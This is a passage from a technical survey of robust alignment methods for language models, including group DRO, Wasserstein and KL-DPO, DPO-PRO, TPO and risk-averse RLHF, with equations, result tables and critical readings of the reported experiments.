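$$\max_\pi\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In each round, the method finds the group with the smallest expected reward under the current policy and takes a reinforcement-learning step to raise that reward. All groups receive the same answer to a prompt, so the policy has to compromise between them, whereas GR-DPO could give each group a different answer. The method can infer the groups without labels if developers know which annotator made each choice and how many groups to look for.

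Jumping to the worst group in every round resembles the earlier group DRO algorithm of Oren and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues found that algorithm unstable in some settings and changed the weights gradually instead. Rewards are also hard to compare across groups. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so adding 2 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group appears worst off. The result therefore depends on how the developer normalises the reward models. GR-DPO avoids this problem because its loss uses only the gaps between rewards.

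In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and annotators simulated by GPT-4. Each of three datasets contained two groups, A and B, with different preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained base model's. The ratios are of group A to group B in the single reward model's training data.

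| Training | P1, A | P1, B | P2, A | P2, B | P3, A | P3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

MaxMin-RLHF gains between 10 and 15 points for group B over the single reward model at 10:1. But the 1:1 row looks like the fairer comparison, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even mix of users for learning their group rewards. The gains for group B in that row are 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so two points correspond to about one prompt. The harm that a single reward does to a minority is much clearer in these numbers than the advantage of MaxMin-RLHF on balanced data.

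### Later work on small groups

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell, and the minority came near parity with the majority only when its share reached about 20%. Chakraborty and colleagues had used 20% in their version. Small groups fare worse because each reward model learns only from its own group's pairs. The main term in the error bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of pairs from group $u$, so for a group with 1% of the data, that term is ten times larger than it would be with the whole dataset. The max-min step then relies on a poorly estimated reward model to protect that group.

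Mukherjee and colleagues let the groups share most of the reward model. They write the reward parameters of group $u$ as $Bw_u$, where the matrix $B$ holds a small number of traits common to everyone and $w_u$ sets how much each trait counts for the group. $B$ is learnt from all the data, so only the few weights in $w_u$ have to be learnt from a minority's own pairs. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, they report win rates up to 20% higher than those of MaxMin-RLHF. The approach depends on the groups having something in common, and it reduces to MaxMin-RLHF when they don't.

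Other successors keep the worst-group objective. *MPO* (2025) treats MaxMin-RLHF as a weighted sum of rewards in which an adversary picks the weights, and offers a post-processing method for mixing preferences. *TPO* (2026) builds on group DRO with a three-level robust version of DPO for data unlike the training set. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) presents GR-DPO as a training objective for answering questions about European Union financial regulation.

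### What the protection assumes

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. GR-DPO also needs one for every prompt after deployment, because the label is part of the prompt. If nobody knows which country a user comes from, the prompt has no label, and the policy was not trained on prompts like that. Inferring the labels or using wrong ones causes other problems.

The data from each group must also represent that group, which is harder for small groups. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' image experiments, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, they added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

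A large sample doesn't help if the labels omit some respondents' answers. The survey experiment reduced each country to its most popular answer, so a policy could score perfectly on Japan while ignoring every Japanese respondent who disagreed. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, object to treating a group as if it had one opinion. They train a model to match the distribution of beliefs within a group, and report that DPO fails to match it on both synthetic opinions and film reviews.

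Finally, the guarantee covers only deployments that are mixtures of the named groups. It does not hold if a new group appears or if the mix of prompts within an existing group changes. In the earlier example, 5% of the best-served group's prompts had a loss of 2.1. If users sent only those prompts, the loss would be well above the worst-group loss of 1.2.

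## Protecting against shifts in the preference data

A developer cannot always name the groups that matter, because the dataset may have no group labels or future users may come from a population that supplied none of the data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that preferences differ between regions, demographic groups and languages, and change over time while the training data stays the same. They place the ambiguity set around the whole dataset instead of around the weights of named groups. The adversary can then choose any distribution within a given radius of the training data, even one that matches no mixture of groups.

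This approach needs no group labels, but it protects future users only if the set contains a distribution close to theirs. Whether it does depends on how the developer measures the distance between distributions and on which parts of the data the adversary may change.

### Reweighting pairs and moving them

Let $z$ stand for one observation, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response won. Xu and colleagues propose two methods that share the objective

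$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\,D(P,\widehat P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss, $\widehat P$ is the distribution of the training data and $\rho$ is the radius. KL-DPO uses the KL divergence for $D$, and Wasserstein DPO uses the Wasserstein distance.

A KL adversary can only reweight existing pairs, whereas a Wasserstein adversary can also move weight to new ones. Even with an unlimited radius, the KL adversary cannot raise the expected loss above the highest loss of any pair in the data. For example, if every training prompt is in English, the KL adversary can only put weight on English prompts.

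The Wasserstein distance measures how far weight has to travel to turn one distribution into another. Its second-order form is

$$W_2(P,\widehat P)=\min_{\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,z')^2\big]},$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of matching the weight in $P$ to the weight in $\widehat P$, and $d$ is a distance between observations. Moving one pair in a hundred by a distance of 1 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, and so does moving every pair by 0.1.

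Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) call $d$ the ground cost. They stress that it determines what an algorithm treats as similar, and list choosing it badly among the reasons such methods fail. A good ground cost is hard to find for text. "How do I start taking this drug?" and "How do I stop taking this drug?" differ by one word and may lie close together in an embedding space (where text is represented as vectors), although a good answer to one is a bad answer to the other. A Swahili translation of the first question may lie farther away, although the same advice would serve. A ball wide enough to reach the translation would then also contain pairs in which the adversary had changed the question but kept the old preference.

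Reweighting suits deployments where users bring familiar kinds of prompts in new proportions. It can also represent some changes in preference. In the earlier example, 80% of labellers preferred response A and 20% preferred B. A deployment made up entirely of people who prefer B has a KL divergence of $\log 5\approx1.61$ from the data, so a KL ball with a radius larger than that contains it. But if every labeller in the data had preferred A, no KL ball would contain users who prefer B.

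### Turning the two objectives into training steps

The developer has no samples from the adversary's distribution, so training cannot simply alternate between the two players. Xu and colleagues replace each inner maximum with a formula that uses only the training pairs.

For KL-DPO, they weight each pair by

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/t}}$$

and take a gradient step on the weighted loss. This is the exponential tilt that entropic risk also produces. Xu and colleagues write the temperature $t$ as $\tau$, but it is the reciprocal of the strength $\tau$ in entropic risk, so a lower temperature means a more aggressive adversary. They fix $t$ instead of recomputing it to match a radius. The algorithm therefore behaves like entropic risk and not like a KL ball.

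Their experiments use temperatures from 0.1 to 0.005. At 0.1, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. At 0.005, the same gap multiplies the weight by $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million. All pairs start training with the same loss and weight, but once their losses diverge, training at 0.005 depends almost entirely on the pair with the highest loss.

For Wasserstein DPO, suppose that the adversary moves observation $z_i$ by a small vector $\delta_i$. The loss on it rises by about $\nabla_z\ell_i\cdot\delta_i$. If the root mean square length of the moves may not exceed $\rho$, the adversary does best by moving each observation along its own gradient, and farther where the gradient is longer. This gives

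$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{W}}(\theta)\approx\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\nabla_z\ell_i\rVert_2^2}.$$

If two pairs have gradients of lengths 1 and 3, the root mean square of the lengths is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, so a radius of 0.1 adds about 0.224 to the loss. Training therefore favours policies whose loss changes little when the input changes slightly.

Xu and colleagues take this approximation from Gao and colleagues (2022), who prove it for a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Sampling error shrinks at that rate as a dataset grows, but the difference between two countries' preferences does not shrink when a developer collects more data from one of them, so the result does not cover that kind of shift. The formula also needs inputs that can change by small amounts. Text cannot, so the gradient has to be taken with respect to embeddings, and a slightly changed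 embedding may not correspond to any sentence.

### How much data the robust optimum needs

Let $\theta^{\text{W}}$ be the robust optimum for the true training distribution and $\hat\theta$ the one computed from $n$ pairs. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^{\text{W}}\rVert_2^2\ \le\ \frac{1}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

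Here $K$ is the largest possible loss, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the logistic loss curves. The distance itself shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. They attribute the slower rate to a step in the proof for DPO that fails when the loss is a maximum over distributions, so the slower rate may come from the method of proof rather than the problem. KL-DPO has the same rate, but its constant grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

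The theorem covers log-linear policies with parameters of length at most $B$. It also requires good coverage, meaning that under every distribution in the ambiguity set, the features of the two responses differ in every direction by an amount that $\lambda$ measures. This assumption rules out large radii, because an adversary with a large radius can put nearly all the weight on a few similar pairs and leave some directions uncovered.

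The bound is of little use for datasets of ordinary size. With $\beta=0.1$, $B=10$, $\lambda=0.01$ and 95% confidence, no two permitted parameter vectors are more than 20 apart, but the bound stays above 20 until $n$ reaches about 950 million pairs.

### Tests of Wasserstein DPO and KL-DPO

In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences from a mixture of two scores, one for expressing anger and one for expressing fear. Fear dominated the training mixture, and the test mixtures moved gradually towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the test mixture moved away, while the performance of the two robust methods stayed roughly constant. The second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of these qualities and tested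 it on five, three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. They present these results only in charts, but the experiments address the question directly because the preferences at test time differ from those in training.

They report exact numbers for their third experiment. For each prompt in HelpSteer2, a public dataset, they generated ten responses and used the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest as a preference pair. They then tested the trained models on six standard benchmarks, including IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MuSR, which measures multi-step reasoning.

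| Model and training | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, KL-DPO ($t=0.05$) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1B, Wasserstein DPO ($\rho=0.01$) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KL-DPO ($t=0.005$) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
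| 3B, Wasserstein DPO ($\rho=0.005$) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KL-DPO ($t=0.01$) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KL-DPO makes large gains in instruction following and, on the two bigger models, in mathematics, but the 8B model loses 8 points on MuSR. Wasserstein DPO's results are much closer to DPO's. Xu and colleagues did not run it on the 8B model because it required too much compute.

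The 8B baseline looks weak, since after DPO it scores 0.03 in mathematics, less than the 1B model. *TPO* reports that the same 8B model scores 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% in mathematics after ordinary DPO on different preference data, close to KL-DPO's results here. Much of the gain may therefore come from avoiding damage that this particular DPO run did to the model. In the same later paper, Wasserstein DPO averages 28.0% over the six benchmarks on the 1B model, slightly below DPO's 28.3%. These benchmarks measure general ability, so a higher score is only indirect evidence that a model copes with new preferences.

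### When only the labels are in doubt

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that an ambiguity set around the whole dataset guards against the wrong uncertainty. Developers draw prompts from a pool they control and sample responses from a model they know, so collecting more data reduces the uncertainty about both. Labels stay noisy however many are collected, because people disagree, change their minds and make mistakes, and the language models that now often replace them also make mistakes. An adversary that controls the prompts, responses and labels can also put weight on very unlikely prompts, so the model is trained for cases that rarely occur.

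Their method, DPO-PRO, leaves every prompt and response as it is and gives the adversary only the label. It starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, for example the share of annotators who chose $y_1$. The adversary may replace $q$ with any probability $p$ that satisfies the chi-squared constraint

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho .$$

The expected loss on the pair is $p\,\ell_1+(1-p)\,\ell_{-1}$, where $\ell_1$ is the loss if $y_1$ wins and $\ell_{-1}$ the loss if $y_2$ wins. It is linear in $p$, so the worst $p$ lies at one end of the permitted interval. Solving the constraint for $p$ gives the two ends, which the method clips so that they remain probabilities:

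$$\hat p=\begin{cases}\min\{1,\ q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if }\ell_1\ge\ell_{-1},\\[2pt] \max\{0,\ q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if }\ell_1<\ell_{-1}.\end{cases}$$

The adversary always moves the probability away from the response that the policy currently favours. Suppose the policy favours $y_1$ and $\rho=0.04$. If $q=0.8$, the square root is $\sqrt{0.04\times0.16}=0.08$, and the probability falls to 0.72. If $q=0.5$, it falls by 0.1 to 0.4. If $q=0.99$, it falls by only 0.02. The formula is exact and takes very little computation, because it doesn't require a search for the worst case.

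The losses under a pair's two possible labels differ by $|\beta h_\pi|$, which is the policy's confidence in its preferred response. DPO-PRO therefore adds to the DPO loss a penalty equal to this confidence times the adversary's shift in the label probability. The shift is largest when annotators are split, so the penalty for confidence is greatest on contested pairs.

The effect on the trained policy follows from the same formula. If the policy could set the value of $\beta h_\pi$ for each pair freely, DPO would choose $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 1.39 at $q=0.8$. DPO-PRO uses 0.72 in place of 0.8 and chooses 0.94. When $q$ is close enough to one half, the adversary can make either response the likely loser, and the best value is zero. This happens whenever

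$$\left|q-\tfrac12\right|\le\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}} .$$

With $\rho=0.04$, the range is about 0.40 to 0.60. For pairs in that range, the DPO-PRO loss is lowest when the trained policy keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for the two responses, regardless of which response the labels favor.

Many datasets have only one label for each pair, so $q$ is 0 or 1. The chi-squared constraint then allows no shift away from $q$, so DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. If a developer still wants protection, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the labels 1 and 0 with $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

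Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, with the language model Phi-3-mini. A reward model supplied the true preference probability $q^*$ for each pair, and they trained on the corrupted probability $(1-\alpha)q^*+\alpha(1-q^*)$. They compared the method with DPO and Dr. DPO, an earlier method from Wu and colleagues (2025) for noisy preference pairs. Dr. DPO applies DRO with a KL ambiguity set to the pairs and trains on an exponential average of their losses. Xu and colleagues regard Dr. DPO as the closest work to their own, but note that its tests do not include a shift in preferences.

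The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's answer beat the preferred answer in the dataset, first according to the reward model and then according to GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Reward, $\alpha=0$ | Reward, $0.3$ | Reward, $0.6$ | GPT, $\alpha=0$ | GPT, $0.3$ | GPT, $0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 | 43.77 | 36.19 | 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 | 44.85 | 38.84 | 25.51 |
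| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 | 43.24 | 35.17 | 28.75 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 31.31 | 27.70 | 23.21 | 41.71 | 33.33 | 28.98 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 | 40.33 | 33.54 | 27.97 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO does best on the reward-based measures at every noise level, but in their table DPO and Dr. DPO both do better at $\alpha=0.3$. DPO-PRO leads on both measures only at $\alpha=0.6$. At that setting, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.42, so the training data favours the worse response. Every corrupted probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and at $\rho=0.1$ DPO-PRO's optimal policy for all of them is the reference policy. Its advantage there comes from learning less from misleading labels, and a developer could get the same protection by not training on them.

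The second test used a public-health task. The non-profit ARMMAN sends health messages by phone to mothers in India and can make only a limited number of personal calls each week. Kim and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model to turn requests such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" into a scoring rule for choosing whom to call. With clean labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With labels corrupted at $\alpha=0.3$, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Nothing in the method explains why corrupted labels would raise DPO-PRO's win rate by almost 29 points, so these figures may vary too much from run to run to rank the methods.

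The case for trusting the prompts also depends on who will use the model. More data from the same pool reduces sampling error, but it does not make the pool resemble the users in a new market. The label set does not cover a change of population either. If the model in the 80–20 case served only the minority, the probability of preferring A would fall from 0.8 to 0, and covering that shift requires $\rho=4$. The largest radius in these experiments, 0.1, lets the probability fall only to 0.67. DPO-PRO guards against somewhat unreliable labels, which is a narrower problem than the one Xu and colleagues set out to solve.

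### Separate radii for groups, prompts and labels

Group weights, prompts and labels can all shift at once, and a single radius gives the developer no way to treat them differently. Jian and Yang, in *TPO*, give each its own limit. Their objective nests three maximisations:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\omega}\ \sum_g\omega_g\ \max_{Q_g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim Q_g}\Big[\max_{\varepsilon\le\rho^S}\big\{(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(M)+\varepsilon\,\varphi(-M)\big\}\Big].$$

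Here $M=\beta h_\pi$ is the policy's margin in favour of the recorded winner, and $\varphi(M)=\log(1+e^{-M})$ is the DPO loss. The adversary sets the group weights $\omega$ at the outer level, changes the prompts within each group at the middle level, and reverses a label with probability $\varepsilon$ at the inner level. The response pairs stay fixed. The adversary can solve for the labels first, then the prompts, then the group weights, because its choice of labels does not restrict its choice of prompts.

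Groups have no natural distance between them, so TPO treats every pair of groups as equally far apart. The Wasserstein distance then becomes total variation, and the group weights must stay within a total-variation ball of radius $\rho^\omega$ around the groups' shares of the training data. With $\rho^\omega=0.2$, a group with 3% of the data can receive at most 23% of the weight.

The label adversary has a simple solution. Since $\varphi(-M)-\varphi(M)=M$, reversing the label with probability $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by $\varepsilon M$. This raises the loss only if the policy already favours the recorded winner, so the adversary uses its full allowance when $M>0$ and does nothing otherwise. The worst-case loss is

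$$\varphi(M)+\rho^S\max(0,M).$$

The penalty is one-sided, since it restrains confidence in the recorded winner but never excuses a policy that prefers the loser. For positive $M$ the derivative is $-\frac{1}{1+e^M}+\rho^S$, which is zero at

$$M^*=\log\frac{1-\rho^S}{\rho^S}.$$

When all the labels agree, TPO has a finite best margin, but DPO does not. TPO's best margin is $\log9\approx2.2$ with $\rho^S=0.1$ and about 4.6 with $\rho^S=0.01$. At $\rho^S=0.5$ or more, it is zero and the policy learns nothing from the labels. Unlike DPO-PRO, TPO protects against errors in single yes-or-no labels, because its limit assigns a finite penalty to reversing a label, while a chi-squared ball excludes such reversals.

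TPO adds a perturbation $\delta$ to each prompt's embedding, with a penalty of $\frac12\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The exact problem lets the adversary move some prompts far if it leaves others alone. Jian and Yang simplify it by fixing the weight on the penalty and capping each prompt's perturbation at $\lVert\delta\rVert^2\le2\rho^X$. Each training step first perturbs the prompts to raise the loss, then shifts the group weights towards groups with high loss, and finally updates the policy. In their main experiments, the perturbation is a single gradient step with step size 0.001. The largest prompt radius they tried, 0.01, would limit this step only if the gradient's norm exceeded about 141. That may be why accuracy soon stopped improving as the radius grew.

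Setting $\rho^X=\rho^S=0$ leaves every prompt and label unchanged. The two inner maximisations disappear, and the objective reduces to $\max_\omega\sum_g\omega_g\mathcal{L}_g$, where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the DPO loss of group $g$. This is group DRO with a limit on the weights. At $\rho^\omega=1$ the limit has no effect, and the objective becomes the worst-group loss of GR-DPO.

Jian and Yang prove that the parameters approach the robust optimum at a rate of about $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. Their assumptions resemble those of Xu and colleagues. They assume that the policy is log-linear and that the coverage condition holds for every permitted weighting and perturbation. If the smallest group has 300 of a dataset's 10,000 pairs, the rate is 2.4 times worse than it would be if it depended on the size of the full dataset. One step of the proof weights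 each group's error by the largest share the adversary can give that group, so a small group's error counts for less when $\rho^\omega$ is small.

### What the three radii contribute

The main experiment again used texts that express emotions. Jian and Yang sorted the pairs into six groups by clustering their embeddings, and trained on mixtures dominated by fear. The table shows accuracy in the worst group for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, averaged over three runs. "Label shift" means the test preferences favoured anger instead of fear.

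| Training | No shift | Group shift | Prompt shift | Label shift | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.78 | 76.15 | 76.98 | 78.16 | 76.40 |
| Dr. DPO | 81.36 | 77.06 | 76.84 | 75.86 | 75.22 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.13 | 78.90 | 82.20 | 81.46 | 78.76 |
| TPO, groups only | 77.27 | 76.76 | 78.28 | 79.24 | 76.11 |
| TPO, prompts only | 83.77 | 80.43 | 81.05 | 83.03 | 79.65 |
| TPO, labels only | 78.28 | 77.98 | 79.75 | 79.99 | 76.11 |
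| TPO, all three | 85.12 | 81.65 | 82.56 | 82.34 | 79.94 |

The prompt perturbation accounts for most of the gain. Used alone, it beats the group adversary under group shift and the label adversary under label shift. It also beats the full method under label shift. The group adversary barely improves on DPO, even in the test designed for it. TPO's largest gain over DPO, 7.3 points, appears when there is no shift. The perturbation may therefore work mainly as a general guard against overfitting. That would also explain why Wasserstein DPO, which has a similar gradient penalty, does well in the same table.

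Results on other models differ. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, TPO's worst-group accuracy averaged only 0.45 points above DPO's over the four shifts, and Wasserstein DPO did worse than DPO under the combined shift. On the 3B versions of Qwen and LLaMA, TPO's gains were 3.3 and 4.7 points. The standard deviations of individual worst-group results reach almost 3 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Jian and Yang chose the radii by accuracy on unshifted validation data, so the test shifts did not influence the choice.

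In a separate test of the label component alone, between 10% and 40% of the training labels were reversed. rDPO, which corrects for an assumed rate of random errors, did best when the reversals were random. When an attacker instead reversed the labels of the clearest pairs, Dr. DPO did well at low reversal rates and TPO did best at high ones. Attacking clear pairs does the most damage to a policy that becomes very confident about them, and the finite margin prevents that confidence.

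The full method added about 15 minutes to DPO's training time for a 1B model on two H100 processors, and the prompt perturbation accounted for about 10 of them.

The shifts in these tests do not match the ambiguity sets well. The group shift changed the groups' shares from 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% to equal shares. This is a total variation distance of 0.32, while the largest group radius in the search was 0.2, so the ambiguity set used in training never contained the test distribution. The prompt shift replaced at most one word in each prompt with a synonym, from a list of six words. That is a far milder change than a new topic or language. Jian and Yang acknowledge that perturbed embeddings may miss some real changes in wording, and suggest substituting words or paraphrasing prompts instead.

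Increasing the radius does not protect against reversed preferences. If new users prefer the response that the training labels rejected, the set includes them only at $\rho^S=1$, but the best policy already ignores the labels from $\rho^S=0.5$ upwards. No single answer can satisfy two populations with opposite preferences, so a policy that guards against both has to stay neutral between the two responses.

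## Protecting against one policy's worst outcomes

The adversaries in the previous two sections act on the training data, but much of the harm developers worry about comes from the policy's own responses. If a model answers a prompt well 999 times and abusively once, its average reward barely changes. The bad responses may not belong to any group a developer could have named in advance.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that a deployed model may receive billions of queries, so a failure with a probability of one in a million would happen thousands of times. Limiting the expected harm doesn't solve this problem. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object that very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 99 responses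 have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of 50, the mean is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. The alternative is to apply a risk measure to the outcomes themselves, so that training gives the worst ones more weight, whichever group they come from.

### One bad group or rare failures everywhere

Suppose four groups each contribute a quarter of the prompts, and a response earns a reward of 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is harmful. Model A responds harmfully 20% of the time to each prompt in one group and never in the other three. Model B responds harmfully 5% of the time to every prompt.

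| Measure of reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean in the worst group | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| CVaR at 0.1 over all responses pooled | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CVaR at 0.1 for each prompt, then averaged over prompts | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Group DRO detects the problem in model A but not the one in model B. Each of B's groups has a mean reward of 0.95, so the adversary cannot lower the mean by reweighting them, and group DRO puts no more pressure on B's failures than ordinary training does. Pooled CVaR is sensitive to the failures in both models, but it doesn't show that all of A's occur in a single group. CVaR computed separately for each prompt ranks A above B, because three quarters of A's prompts are completely safe, whereas group DRO ranks B above A.

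### Training on the worst responses in a batch

Chaudhary and colleagues apply CVaR to the return, which here is essentially the reward for a complete response. Their method, risk-averse RLHF, changes one step of ordinary RLHF. In each iteration, the policy generates one response to each of 128 prompts, and a fixed reward model scores the responses. The algorithm then updates the policy on only the lowest-scoring responses, with the usual KL penalty.

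The ranking covers the whole batch, so the random quantity is the reward when both the prompt and the response to it are drawn at random. The CVaR of this reward is the pooled CVaR in the table. A response can fall in the low-reward tail because its prompt was hard, even if the policy could hardly have answered it better.

The standard gradient estimate for CVaR multiplies each selected response's gradient by its reward minus the tail threshold. This difference is never positive, so the update can only make the selected responses less likely. Chaudhary and colleagues instead use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with a learned prediction. A response in the tail can therefore become more likely if its reward was higher than predicted.

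A policy that trains only on its failures may see too few successes to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start from a model already tuned on positive text and introduce the risk aversion gradually, following earlier work by Greenberg and colleagues (2022). With $B$ responses in a batch, $M$ iterations in total and a target level $\alpha$, the number kept at iteration $m$, after the first $i_0$ iterations, is

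$$B_0=\left\lceil B\,\max\left(\alpha,\ 1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m-i_0}{\lceil\rho M\rceil-i_0}\right)\right\rceil .$$

The algorithm uses the full batch for the first $i_0$ iterations. In the film-review experiment, $B=128$, $M=194$, $i_0=30$, $\rho=0.95$ and $\alpha=0.4$. The number of responses kept is 128 for the first 30 iterations, then falls steadily to 52, where it stays for the last ten. Over the whole run, the policy trains on about 73% of its responses, so the procedure is much less risk-averse than its nominal level suggests.

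In each task, a small model continues a text. It must finish film reviews positively, or continue Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity, even when the opening is hostile. Classifiers supply the rewards. The table compares ordinary RLHF with the risk-averse version. Chaudhary and colleagues report averages for both methods in only two of the settings.

| Task and model | Tail, RLHF | Tail, risk-averse | Average, RLHF | Average, risk-averse |
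|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 (three runs) | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | – |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 (three runs) | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 (one run) | 2.44 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J (one run) | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |

Tail results improve in every setting, but the tail is made up of prompts rather than responses. For film reviews, it contains the prompts that the classifier scored at −2.5 or below before the model had written anything. The results therefore show that the method does better on hostile openings, but not how often the model writes something terrible after a harmless one.

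The higher averages are surprising, since ordinary RLHF optimises the average and the risk-averse method doesn't. The risk-averse policy may have scored higher because it moved farther from its starting point. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of good text, rose from 22.1 to 23.0 on GPT-J and from 147 to 155 on the web-text task. When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 on film reviews, the reward and the perplexity both rose. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF might also raise both, so a fair test would compare the two methods at equal distance from the reference policy.

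### Failures too rare to sample

Selecting the worst responses helps only if the bad ones appear in the batch. The film-review run generated about 25,000 responses, so a one-in-a-million failure had roughly a 2.5% chance of appearing at all. The difficulty grows during training because, as Zhao and colleagues note, an improving policy produces fewer of the outputs whose probability still needs to fall. They add that CVaR methods tend to need many samples.

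RePULSe trains a second language model to find bad outputs by sampling responses in proportion to $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it favours low reward. An entropic-risk adversary would choose the same tilt. The main model then takes an ordinary reinforcement-learning step on its own responses and a further step that lowers the probability of the bad responses the second model finds.

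Zhao and colleagues first tried RePULSe on a toy problem with one prompt, "This man is a", and outputs of at most two tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time). The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact total probability of a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then almost stopped, while RePULSe continued to a much lower level with nearly the same average reward. Each RePULSe update needs about twice the computation, so they gave it only half as many updates. The result supports their explanation of why progress stalls, although finding every kind of bad output is much harder when responses are hundreds of tokens long.

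### One model for many risk levels

Risk-averse RLHF fixes $\alpha$ before training. A developer who wants a cautious medical assistant and a freer writing assistant has to train two models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single policy $\pi(y\mid x,\alpha)$ that receives the risk level as an input, so a user can change it after training. The objective is

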